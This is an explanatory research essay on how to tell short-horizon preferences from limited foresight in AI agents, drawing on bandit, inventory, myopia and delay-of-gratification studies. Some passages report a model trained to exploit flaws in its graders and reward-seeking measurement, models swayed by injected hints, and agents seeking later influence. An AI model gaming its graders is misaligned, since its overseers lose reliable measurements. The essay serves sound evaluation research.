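These models make the four-version experiment harder to interpret. A table of final results puts the outcome of each line of play next to its first move, a connection the models seem not to make themselves. If the table improved their play, the experimenter might conclude that they had not foreseen the outcome, even though they had written it out. To check, the experimenter could add a version that describes each line of play in full but leaves the agent to connect its ending with the first move.

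### The knowing-doing gap

An agent has a knowing-doing gap when it states the right belief or the right action and then does something else. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized model from Google. The model chose 50 times among buttons that gave random rewards, and its goal was to maximize the total. To do this well, a player has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that may be better.

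The researchers told the model to use a standard method that scores each button by its average reward plus a bonus for having been tried rarely. The model had to calculate the scores and then act on them. It identified the button with the highest score in 87 percent of its decisions. But in those decisions it pressed that button only 21 percent of the time, and 58 percent of the time it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64 percent for these greedy choices.)

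Greed here means exploring too little. Given ten buttons and 50 choices, the model tried only about 65 percent of the buttons. An impatient agent would make the same mistake, because exploring means giving up some reward now to get more later. But this model was told to follow the scores, and it had calculated them correctly.

When Schmied and colleagues had the model try every button once at the start, it performed nearly as well as the standard method. They conclude that the model can choose well once it has enough information. This doesn't rule out impatience, because an impatient agent would also press the best button after trying them all.

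An agent can show a knowing-doing gap only when it knows the answer. *PaperGuide* (2026) ran a similar test with three buttons on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model reasoned correctly in only 13.7 percent of decisions and acted on its reasoning in about 42 percent of those, so for a model like this, failing to calculate is a larger problem than failing to act on the answer.

### Diagnosing a problem and paying too much to fix it

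*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, July 2026) tests for the gap in a longer task with newer models. It puts a model in charge of an importer's stock for 26 weeks. Sea freight costs 4 dollars per unit and takes at least three weeks, air freight costs 15 dollars and arrives the next week, and each unit of unmet demand costs 20 dollars. Six conditions, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, change over time, and the model sees only their symptoms. Each week it has to explain in writing what it thinks is happening before it can place an order.

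To find out how much a correct diagnosis is worth, the researchers needed something to compare the models with. A reference player who knew the hidden conditions would have an unfair advantage, and its lead would mix up failures to diagnose with failures to act. They therefore built a reference policy that receives only the information the model receives. It works out the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest of a small set of actions. At the other end of the scale is a simple rule that ignores all symptoms and tops up the stock to a fixed level. The skill score is

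skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of model) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference policy)

One episode cost $9,101 under the simple rule, $6,932 under the reference policy and $8,539 under Claude Sonnet 5. Compared with the simple rule, the model saved $562 and the reference policy saved $2,169, so the model's skill was 562/2,169, or 0.26. Skill is negative when a model does worse than the simple rule.

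| Model | Problems it named | Average delay | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 |

All four models detected most of the problems, usually in the week the problems began. The two models that detected them fastest had the worst skill scores, and their orders cost more on average than those of a rule that doesn't detect problems at all.

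The models made errors of both over-ordering and under-ordering. In one episode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly diagnosed the closure of a canal, then locked in freight rates for four weeks and ordered 80 units by air when 117 were already on their way. Demand was about 20 units a week, and the closure lasted two weeks. An impatient agent would hardly pay so much now for protection later. In another episode, Claude Sonnet 5 recognized congestion at the port but ordered nothing because 104 units were in transit. The same congestion was holding up those units, and the model ended with four weeks of empty shelves.

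Deb and Krishnan also found that, during long disruptions, the stock ran out in 34 to 43 percent of the weeks when a model had correctly named a problem. This figure exaggerates the failure to act, because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to get through without running out. All four models ran out of stock more often in weeks when they had noticed a problem than in weeks when they had missed one.

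A model can also name a present problem without foreseeing its consequences. Claude Sonnet 5 knew about the congestion but may not have worked out when the 104 units would arrive, which would be a failure of foresight. The reference policy can forecast better because it knows the exact probabilities with which conditions begin and end, while the models get only a description in words. Showing a model the projected stock and cost for each possible order would help to separate limited foresight from short-horizon preferences. If the model still ordered nothing, a poor forecast would not be the reason.

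### Why a two-way test misreads the gap

Suppose a patient agent sees the final results and correctly answers that waiting brings 30, but takes the 10 anyway because its knowledge doesn't guide its action. A developer using a test that allows only two diagnoses would rule out limited foresight and wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't care about the future. The developer might then try to make the agent more patient when it already is.

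Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and then moved that way. Walking into a wall brings no immediate reward, so an excessive preference for early rewards can hardly explain these moves.

Removing the delay, as in the box experiment, helps test whether the agent uses the table. If the table lists the 30 as available immediately, an impatient agent will take it, but an agent that fails to act on what it reads may still take the 10. An agent that takes the immediate 30 but turns down the delayed 30 is unlikely to have a general problem using the table.

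The experimenter can also ask a separate copy of the agent which action best serves its goal. An impatient agent should name the earlier 10, while a patient agent with a knowing-doing gap should name the later 30. This answer is weaker evidence than the control with no delay, since a model may recommend waiting only because people usually praise patience.

Thinking time can also narrow the gap. Okcu and colleagues estimated a model's beliefs from its activations and its values from its choices, then calculated how much value its actions lost, judged by those estimates. The average loss fell from 0.467 without reasoning to 0.268 after reasoning. The model's estimated beliefs about its position became less precise after reasoning, so better knowledge of the grid doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The estimates are rough, since the inferred values predicted only 45 percent of the moves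 the model made after reasoning in held-out situations. Still, an agent that chooses better after thinking longer may have become better at acting on what it already knew, without looking any further ahead.

### Does the table give away the answer?

An agent that sees a table with a large later reward may conclude that the experimenter wants it to wait, and comply. The experimenter can't detect this by using the irrelevant table of museum opening hours, because that table gives the agent no clue about which choice the experimenter wants.

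Models can be very sensitive to such hints. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b and added a sentence saying that the model's second-favorite move was correct. When the model had given the move it was going to make a probability below 70 percent, it switched to the suggested move every time. Even when that probability was at least 95 percent, it switched in 62.5 percent of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6 percent of cases. The added sentences appeared within the model's reasoning, where they may have more influence than a table in the prompt.

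Some forms of help tell the agent what to do. In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of the next small task on an optimal path, which consistently improved their success in three simple games. This is a good test of whether planning is the missing skill, but it can't separate limited foresight from a short-horizon preference, because an impatient agent that follows instructions would also improve. The experimenter should instead list what happens after every action, in random order, without marking any action as the best.

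As in a thinking-time experiment, the immediate reward should be the better choice in some trials, to expose an agent that reads any table as a request to be patient. These trials won't catch an agent that assumes it should pick whichever action has the largest total. Such an agent would look patient and well informed in every trial, even if it discounts heavily and would have taken the 10 without the table. One check is to add a note to the table saying that previous users usually took the earlier reward, in half of the runs, or that they usually waited, in the other half. The consequences don't change, so if the agent's choices follow the note, it may also be responding to the table out of compliance.

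## Will an agent accept a loss now for a gain later?

Showing an agent a table of consequences may also hint at the answer. One way to avoid the hint is to use an immediate-sacrifice task, where the best total result requires accepting a lower reward now, and not mention the later gain. An agent that works out the later gain by itself and accepts the lower reward to get it has both foreseen the gain and cared about it.

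The choice between 10 now and 30 after three steps is one such task, provided nobody tells the agent about the 30. An agent that waits on purpose shows neither limited foresight nor short-horizon preferences, at least for that delay and that immediate loss. Taking the 10 doesn't show which fault an agent has, since the patient agent with planning depth 2 and the agent with γ = 0.5 both do so.

An agent's refusal to accept a loss now for a gain later is easier to interpret when the task is very simple. In the button task from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing brings +1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. An agent that knows this rule has nothing left to work out, so if it passes a check that it understands the rule and still presses, limited foresight can't be the reason. But an agent that doesn't press might never have discovered the −10 by itself, as in any test that states the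 outcomes.

The sacrifice also has to be deliberate. The same post imagines an agent whose only goal is not to press the button, so it gives up 1 in every episode without considering the next. Some real learning algorithms have also made sacrifices without considering later episodes.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a past self

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had an agent play this game against itself one step earlier. Its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one:

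| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, cooperating brings 1/2 less than defecting. In either column, the reward is 1 higher if the agent cooperated last time. Cooperating therefore costs 1/2 now and brings 1 at the next step, so its value to an agent with discount factor γ is

−1/2 + γ·1

This is positive when γ is above 1/2. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2.

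Krueger and colleagues tested which learning algorithms produce agents that ignore the future. They worried about systems that make their own task easier by changing the world, such as a news recommender that drives away users whose clicks are hard to predict. An agent that cares only about its present reward has no reason to do this. They set the discount factor γ to 0, and an algorithm passed if its agents mostly defected.

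The game is very simple so that either result will be informative. In a complicated task, a learner may miss a profitable strategy because it has too little capacity, too little training or bad luck. In this game, a basic learner adjusts only one number, its probability of defecting. If it still defects after long training, the algorithm probably doesn't push it toward cooperation.

A second test uses prediction instead of a game. The learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for each is 0. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. The bad guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces the error later.

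### Which learners cooperated

The plain algorithm was REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it. With γ = 0, its agents almost always defected. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* explains why with a similar game, in which an agent can take a reward of 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. Taking the 1 earns more reward that day whether the day starts well or badly, and the algorithm doesn't credit the agent for whatever made the day start well. Carlsmith is unsure whether this holds for every algorithm of this type.

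The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still had γ = 0, but they often cooperated when populations were large and intervals were short. Population-based training had the same effect in the prediction test, where learners made the bad guess that led to an easier task later.

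One cause is that the selection process has a longer horizon than the learners. It ranks them by their reward in the last step of the interval, and a learner that cooperated just before that step gets a higher reward. To test this, the researchers replaced the selection process with a second layer of REINFORCE that maximized the total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

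Population-based training produced cooperation even when the interval was a single step, so the cooperation must have a second cause. Suppose five agents all cooperate and earn 0, and one of them switches to defecting. It earns 1/2 in its first step, so training replaces another agent with a copy of it. But a defector that keeps defecting earns −1/2 from its second step onward, less than the cooperators earn, and training soon replaces the defectors with copies of cooperators. Because agents' present behavior resembles their past behavior, training rewards them for having cooperated in the past.

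These agents give up 1/2 at each step and gain from it later, but none of them predicts the later gain or gives it any weight. An observer could easily assume that they do. Carlsmith notes that researchers add a similar layer of selection when they try several algorithms and keep the best one, though he expects this to have a much weaker effect than ordinary training.

### Cooperation from a misleading average

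Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without any selection, in Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate of the value of each action. With γ = 0, this is the average reward the agent has received for that action. The agent chose at random in 10 percent of steps and otherwise picked the action with the higher average. In three of the first five runs, it cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. It ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, and the cooperation persisted in much longer runs.

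An agent tends to repeat its actions, so cooperation usually follows cooperation, which gives a reward of 0, and defection often follows defection, which gives −1/2. The agent can't see its previous action, so it attributes the whole difference in reward to its present one. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the agent would defect.

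In the runs with cooperation, both averages stayed near −0.07. This is enough to work out how the agent behaved. Cooperating pays −1 after a defection and 0 otherwise, so about 7 percent of the cooperative steps followed a defection. Defecting pays 1/2 after a cooperative step and −1/2 otherwise, so about 43 percent of the defections followed a cooperative step. The agent must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, which means that

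0.07 × (cooperative steps) = 0.43 × (defections)

The agent therefore cooperated about 86 percent of the time, in line with the observed rate. A researcher who interpreted these choices as a deliberate trade-off would conclude that γ was above 1/2, even though it was 0.

The effect depends on how the agent starts. Krueger and colleagues gave the agent an invented memory of defecting and receiving −1/2, and set its previous action to cooperation. Without such a start, Q-learning always learned to defect. The experiment shows that an agent can sacrifice immediate reward without foresight or concern for the future, but not that this is common.

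An agent that can reason might use the same correlation on purpose. *Open Problems with Myopia* discusses superrationality, in which an agent assumes that others who reason as it does will make the same choice. For example, if an agent in the prisoner's dilemma has γ = 0 and believes that its previous choice matched its present one with probability p, it expects −(1 − p) from cooperating and 1/2 − p from defecting. It therefore cooperates if p is above 3/4. The agent bases this choice on what it probably did last time, without considering what it will receive next time.

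### Moving the agent to another game

Context swapping breaks the link between an agent's past and present rewards. The experimenter runs several copies of the game and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. A learner that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the next learner in that copy gains 1. The learner can also infer much less from its own cooperation about how the previous player behaved.

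With context swapping, Q-learning passed the test in every run, and learners under population-based training cooperated about as rarely as those under the plain algorithm. The exception was small populations with very short intervals, where learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

If cooperation disappears after swapping, it depended on the benefit returning to the same learner. We would expect this from a misleading average, but also from a far-sighted agent that wants reward for itself, since it would stop accepting the loss once another learner collected the benefit. Context swapping therefore can't distinguish an accidental sacrifice from a deliberate one.

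Showing the agent its previous action would test the difference better. A Q-learning agent with γ = 0 could then average rewards separately for each of the two rows of the reward table, and defecting is better by 1/2 in both. A far-sighted agent would still cooperate, because its present choice would still affect the next step's reward. This proposed control would not remove the effect of selection over longer intervals.

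Krueger and colleagues also tested context swapping in a more realistic setting, a simulated news recommender whose suggestions changed users' interests and how often they came back. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but also changed the users faster. Krueger and colleagues found that context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. They think it is unsuitable there because the copies diverge, so the best recommendations for one copy may be wrong for another.

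### Running the test on a language model

The learners in these experiments started from scratch, and the algorithm defined their goal. A language model is already trained, so the experimenter has to tell it what to pursue. The obvious prompt gives the reward table and asks the model to maximize its reward, but the model could take this to mean its reward in the present step or over the whole game. If the prompt specifies the present step and the model still cooperates, it may care about later steps, or it may have misread the instruction.

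The model may also disbelieve the prompt. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue that statements about rewards in a prompt are an unreliable way to measure what a model pursues, because models can be suspicious of them. Models can also give such statements too much weight. In one of the paper's examples, a model had to produce a random odd number but answered 4 when the prompt contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers.

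A second approach is to train the model on the game with γ = 0, so that it can learn the goal from the rewards. If the model keeps cooperating even though defecting always earns more immediately, misunderstanding is a less likely explanation. But the Q-learning result shows that training with γ = 0 can itself produce cooperation. The experimenter would therefore need to use an algorithm that reliably produces defection in simple agents, and to check that the model tried defecting often enough to learn from it. If the model defects after training, the result doesn't show what it would have done before.

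A third approach is to use the method of Højmark and colleagues, who trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded a certain style of code while another authority, such as the user or the developer, wanted the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If the copies write different code, the difference shows which authority the model follows. The gap in favor of the grader was 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit flaws in its grading, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

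An experimenter could adapt this to the prisoner's dilemma by teaching one copy of a model that graders count the total over all steps and another copy that they count only the present step. If the model pursues reward, the first copy should cooperate more. If both copies cooperate equally often, the model either ignores the grader or cooperates for another reason. Nobody appears to have run this version.

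### Is the model playing a far-sighted character?

A model that cooperates may be imitating a prudent person. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives some reason to expect this from a model trained only to predict text. The training text already exists, so the model's prediction can't change what comes next. Training therefore gives the model no direct reason to write something unlikely now to make later text easier to predict. If such a model sacrifices a reward in a game, imitation is a plausible explanation.

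The post describes another kind of sacrifice that this training does encourage, in which a language model can become slightly worse at predicting the next word in exchange for better predictions further on. This can happen because the model reuses its calculations on earlier words when it predicts later ones, so training shapes those calculations to help with both. In the post's informal experiments, preventing later predictions from shaping earlier calculations during training reduced performance slightly for a model with 117 million parameters and more for larger models, up to 1.5 billion parameters. But this trade-off happens when training sets the model's weights, so it is not evidence that the model takes later rewards into account when it chooses an action.

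Most current agents are also trained with reinforcement learning that rewards them for a whole episode, so accepting a loss for a later gain within one episode is little evidence of whether an agent cares about later episodes. Carlsmith warns that what a developer calls an episode may be shorter than the period over which training actually rewards the model.

A model that reliably gives up rewards now to gain influence later may want the influence, or it may be playing someone who does. The difference has no practical effect in the situation the experimenter tested. But a different prompt may bring out a different character, so the experimenter needs to know the cause to predict what the model will do elsewhere.

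To check whether the model is imitating a character, the experimenter can use many different prompts, or present the game in an invented language with rules unlike anything in the training text. A preference that appears in every version is less likely to come from imitating one character. However, a capable model may recognize a prisoner's dilemma under any description, and a model that doesn't recognize it may not understand the rules.

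The wording of the options can also produce what looks like foresight. Suppose a model has to answer A or B at random, and A commits it to writing an insult in the next sentence. If the model favors B, it may be avoiding having to write the insult. But the prompt also shows A next to an insult, and that association could make the model choose A less often even if it considers only the next word. A useful control is a second prompt that keeps this association but asks only for the letter. If the model avoids A equally often under both prompts, having to write the insult is probably not the reason.

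### Marshmallows for language models

In experiments at Stanford University, young children could eat one treat immediately or wait and get two. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, adapted this test for a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At each of 20 simulated minutes, the model had to say whether it was waiting or eating a marshmallow. It earned 1 point if it ate, which ended the run, and 2 points if it waited until the end.

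The researchers ran the test 19,200 times. They varied the age the model was told to adopt, how much it was told to crave sweets, whether it could see other agents' choices, and whether it had to ask itself questions before deciding. Overall, the model waited to the end in 75.9 percent of runs.

The assigned characters had by far the largest effects. In any given minute, the odds of eating were about 66 times higher for a model playing a child than for one playing an adult. The odds for a model told that it felt neutral about sweets were about 3 percent of those for a model told that it craved them. When the prompt specified neither an age nor a craving, the model waited in nearly every run.

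The points were the same for every character, so the differences show that instructions can give a model a short-horizon preference, or at least make it act as if it had one. The same team repeated the test on eight models in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026). The models waited to the end in 82.4 percent of 84,540 runs. As before, playing a child raised the odds of eating, this time by a factor of 8.65. The explanations also matched the characters. Models that ate while playing a child cited impulse or craving in 53.8 percent of cases, while those playing an older person cited costs and benefits in 63.8 percent. Bogdanov and colleagues caution that such differences may come from goals induced by the prompt rather than traits of the model.

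The benchmark can't show whether a model has foresight, because the prompt in the eight-model study tells the agent that it will receive two marshmallows if it waits 20 minutes. This makes it a stated-outcome test spread over 20 decisions. The marshmallow story is also famous, and a model that has read about it knows that people admire the children who waited.

The benchmark needs careful interpretation even as a measure of patience. An agent with a single per-minute discount factor γ should wait from the start if 2γ²⁰ is greater than 1, which requires γ above about 0.966. As the end approaches, the two marshmallows become more valuable to it, while the one on offer is still worth 1. An agent patient enough to refuse in the first minute should therefore keep refusing, and the same holds for a hyperbolic discounter.

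Gemini ate at the first decision in 12.5 percent of runs, and in another 11.6 percent it waited at first but ate later. Stable impatience can't explain the runs where it ate later. About a 0.75 percent chance per minute of eating by mistake would be enough to produce them. Some agents may also have copied others, since those that could see their peers' choices were somewhat more likely to eat. In the eight-model study, about a fifth of the agents that ate in the last few minutes cited fatigue. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were most likely repeating how people talk about self-control, because a model doesn't get tired of waiting.

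Requiring agents to question themselves did not make them more likely to wait. In the first study, 74.1 percent of agents waited to the end when they had to use the questioning tool, compared with 77.6 percent when it was optional. Across eight models, the effect was smaller but in the same direction. Manakina and colleagues suggest the questions drew attention to the temptation. Since the prompt already stated the outcome, a change in foresight can't explain the difference.

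### Designing a clearer sacrifice

Manakina and colleagues always offered 1 point now or 2 later. Testing losses of several sizes would reveal more. If an agent can lose c points now to gain 1 point at the next step, and it foresees the gain, it should accept the loss whenever its discount factor γ is greater than c. The largest loss it accepts is an estimate of γ. The experimenter should also include a version in which the loss brings no later gain. The table shows what five kinds of agent would do in this proposed experiment.

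| | Pay 0.1, gain 1 later | Pay 0.6, gain 1 later | Pay 0.1, gain nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees the gain, γ = 0.9 | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Foresees the gain, γ = 0.5 | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Foresees the gain, γ = 0 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Patient, but cannot foresee the gain | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Always picks what sounds patient | Pays | Pays | Pays |

The version with no later gain identifies an agent that accepts a loss out of habit or to appear prudent. It won't identify a model that imitates a person who calculates well, because that person would also refuse a loss that brings no gain.

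The third and fourth agents refuse every time. A version of the test that states the later gain would distinguish them, because only the patient agent would then accept the loss. Krueger and colleagues also ran versions of their game in which cooperating caused no loss or brought an immediate gain. An agent that turns down an immediate gain has a problem unrelated to the future, such as a misunderstanding of the rules or a failure in training.

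The task should not resemble a well-known story, because words such as "marshmallow", "cooperate" and "temptation" suggest which answer people would praise. A bare choice between two rewards may also lead the model to suspect a test. The experimenter could instead hide the choice in ordinary work. For example, an agent that fills warehouse orders might lose 6 points by relabeling a shelf but save 10 points on the next order, because that order needs the same parts. The prompt would list the orders but not mention the saving. In some runs, the next order would need different parts, so relabeling would save nothing. In others, relabeling would save only 4 points, so even a perfectly patient agent should not do it.

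## Do larger stakes change a short-sighted choice?

An agent that refuses a small loss now might accept it for a larger gain later. "Raising the stakes" can mean raising only the later reward, which tests how much weight the agent gives it, or raising all the rewards by the same factor, which tests whether the agent tries harder when more depends on its choice.

### Raising only the later reward

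In the choice between 10 now and 30 after three steps, the agent with γ = 0.5 values a later reward of X at 0.125 × X. It starts to wait when this exceeds 10, so it switches once X is above 80. In general, an agent with full lookahead that can take S now or X after t steps switches at

X = S / γᵗ

The patient agent with depth 2 never switches to waiting. Its calculation stops at the second step, so a reward at the third step doesn't affect its choice, whether the reward is 30 or 3 million. An agent that starts to wait as the later reward grows therefore suggests a short-horizon preference, while one that never does suggests limited foresight.

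This works only if the agent has to find the later reward itself. In the warehouse task, the experimenter could raise the later gain without mentioning it, by having the next order call for more of the parts on the relabeled shelf.

A conspicuous reward can also attract an agent that hasn't worked out what the reward is worth. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS-20B navigated small mazes, some of which contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key about two thirds of the time. A stakes experiment therefore needs a control in which the same large number appears where no action can reach it.

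### When the switching point misleads

An agent with a very low discount factor may not switch at any reward the experimenter tries. With γ = 0.1, the later reward has to exceed 10,000, and with γ = 0.01 it has to exceed 10 million. An experimenter who stopped at 1,000 would wrongly diagnose limited foresight in both cases. Testing with a one-step delay helps, because the depth-2 agent then waits for any reward above 10, while the agent with γ = 0.1 waits only for rewards above 100.

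Noisy forecasts cause the opposite mistake, making an agent that doesn't discount look as if it does. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, such an agent values a later reward of X on average at X/(1 + 3α), where α measures the noise added at each step. At α = 1, it switches to the later reward when X reaches about 40, just as an agent with γ = 0.63 would. At α = 7/3, it switches at 80, like an agent with γ = 0.5.

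More thinking time can distinguish these last two agents. If it halves the noise variance, the noisy forecaster's switching point falls from 80 to 45, while the discounting agent's stays at 80.

The noisy forecaster also switches gradually. In the earlier example with α = 1, it waited for a reward of 30 in 39 percent of trials. It would wait for 40 in 50 percent of trials and for 80 in 88 percent. A sharp switch at one amount is therefore evidence against noisy forecasts, but a gradual switch doesn't distinguish them from impatience, because an impatient agent may also choose inconsistently.

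### Multiplying both rewards by ten

Now suppose the choice is between 100 now and 300 after three steps. The agent with γ = 0.5 values the 300 at 37.5, so it takes the 100. The depth-2 agent also takes the 100, because it doesn't look far enough ahead to see the 300. Multiplying both rewards by ten doesn't change the choice of any agent with a fixed discount factor and a fixed depth.

Higher stakes can change the choice if they make the agent think more. Suppose an agent normally looks two steps ahead, but looks three ahead when it sees a reward of 100. It then finds the later reward of 300 and waits for it. Raising only the later reward doesn't change this agent's choice, because it still sees the same 10 and has no reason to look further. The table shows what six kinds of agent would do in this proposed experiment.

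| | 10 now or 30 later | 10 now or 90 later | 100 now or 300 later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, depth 2 | Takes 10 | Takes 10 | Takes 100 |
| Patient, depth 2, but 3 when it sees 100 | Takes 10 | Takes 10 | Waits |
| Full lookahead, γ = 0.5 | Takes 10 | Waits | Takes 100 |
| Full lookahead, γ = 0.1 | Takes 10 | Takes 10 | Takes 100 |
| Patient, noisy forecasts, α fixed at 1 | Usually takes 10 | Usually waits | Usually takes 100 |
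| Full lookahead, patient, waiting costs it 25 | Takes 10 | Waits | Waits |

The last agent prefers not to wait, perhaps because its training favored finishing quickly. It subtracts 25 from any later reward, which matters a lot when the reward is 30 and very little when it is 300. An experimenter who tried only the tenfold increase could mistake this agent for one that looks further ahead when the stakes are high.

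### Why people discount large sums less

People often become more patient when the immediate and delayed sums both grow, which economists call the magnitude effect. Someone might take 10 dollars today over 15 in a year, but wait a year for 1,500 dollars rather than take 1,000 today. A single discount factor can't produce this pattern.

Gershman and Bhui (2020), in *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, explain it through foresight. They take Gabaix and Laibson's patient agent and let it reduce the noise in its forecasts by making more mental effort. Effort is costly, so the agent makes more of it when the reward is large. Under their assumptions, the best amount of effort gives

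α = 1 / (β·r)

where r is the size of the reward and β measures how strongly effort responds to it. If β = 1/30, a reward of 30 has α = 1, so the agent takes the 10 as before. A reward of 300 has α = 0.1. The agent values it at about 231 and waits, even though the alternative is now 100.

The theory predicts that choices about large sums are less random as well as more patient, because less noise goes into them. Gershman and Bhui found both patterns when they reanalyzed the choices of 1,284 people, and their model fit those choices better than several versions of hyperbolic discounting. They also reanalyzed an experiment in which some of the 1,382 participants had to justify their choices in writing. Having to write a justification made people more patient, mainly about small sums, which is the expected result if people already think carefully about large ones. However, in their own experiment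 with 221 people, the best-fitting model was a hyperbolic one in which discounting simply varies with the amount.

A fixed cost of waiting could also contribute to the magnitude effect. An agent with perfect foresight might discount at 5 percent a year and want one extra dollar for having to wait at all. It would ask for 11.51 dollars in a year instead of 10 dollars now, which looks like a rate of about 15 percent. It would ask for 1,052.27 dollars in a year instead of 1,000 dollars now, which looks like a rate of about 5 percent.

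The theory is also harder to apply to AI agents in long tasks, because an agent can decide to think harder about a large reward only if it already knows that the reward is large. In the human experiments, the question stated both sums, but an agent that has to discover the later reward itself can respond only to the stakes it already knows about.

### A month's income for a right answer

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested whether people reason better when much more money depends on it. They gave reasoning problems to 1,236 college students in Nairobi. One group could earn a bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer, and the other could earn about $130, more than the median participant's monthly income.

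The problems included trick questions, such as what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The answer is 5, but many people say 10. Participants also estimated the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer, and most of them ignored how rare the disease is. In another problem, they chose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. The mammogram and card problems each came in an abstract version and a more intuitive one.

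The students with the large bonus spent 39 percent longer on each question, but their accuracy hardly improved. The table shows the share of correct answers with the small bonus, the change with the large one, and the biggest improvement consistent with the data at 95 percent confidence.

| Problem | Correct with small bonus | Change with large bonus | Biggest plausible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
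| Trick questions | 38% | +9.9 points | 18 points |
| Rare disease, abstract | 11% | −2.7 points | 4 points |
| Rare disease, intuitive | 25% | +7.5 points | 18 points |
| Four cards, abstract | 19% | −4.8 points | 3 points |
| Four cards, intuitive | 59% | +2.8 points | 14 points |

Only the improvement on the trick questions was statistically significant. The large bonus also made no difference on a problem that tested whether an irrelevant number influenced people's estimates. Researchers asked to predict the results had expected performance to be about 25 percent better with the large bonus than with the small one.

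Enke and colleagues suggest that the students mostly lacked the right way of looking at the problem, and that trying harder doesn't provide it. On the trick questions, though, a little reflection is enough to reject the tempting answer. More effort may also fail to correct limited foresight, because an agent can think longer without looking further ahead. So if a tenfold increase in all the rewards leaves a choice unchanged, the agent may still have limited foresight.

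People in the experiment didn't choose between earlier and later rewards, so it doesn't measure their patience. It also tested only a moderate increase in thinking. The bonus was a hundred times larger, but on average people spent just over a minute longer on each question.

### Do AI agents use the abilities they have?

An AI agent might likewise perform below its ability because it doesn't try hard enough. To measure this, an experimenter has to know how well the agent could have done. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, estimated this from the agent's performance on smaller tasks. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

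goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (attainable result − random result)

The random result is what an agent would achieve by acting at random. The attainable result is what this agent would achieve if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as it could, even if its result was poor, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

The experiments used a simulated world with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimeters high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 percent. For an 8-centimeter block, that is 0.8 centimeters, or 0.4 after averaging four measurements. The other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers despite random disturbances, and to do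 all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

To find the attainable result for the first task, the researchers had the model estimate the height of single blocks in separate runs and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes the same errors and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose this builder's towers average 17 centimeters and random towers average 15 centimeters. A model whose towers average 16 centimeters would then have a goal-directedness of (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

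Most of the eight models scored below 1 on some tasks, especially those that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build something afterwards than when it only had to estimate a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building anyway, a small example of the knowing-doing gap.

Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the measurements one block at a time within a single conversation than when the models organized the same work themselves. A longer conversation therefore doesn't fully explain the drop.

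This looks like impatience, because the benefit of a careful measurement comes only when the tower is finished. Everitt and colleagues raise the possibility that models are less impatient when a subtask comes at the end, since some models followed building instructions as well within a larger task as in isolation. But GPT-4o did worse at building within the larger task, even though building came last. The models may also have failed to foresee how much a bad measurement would harm the tower. They nearly always understood that they had to measure first, but the experiment didn't test whether they could predict the effect of an error.

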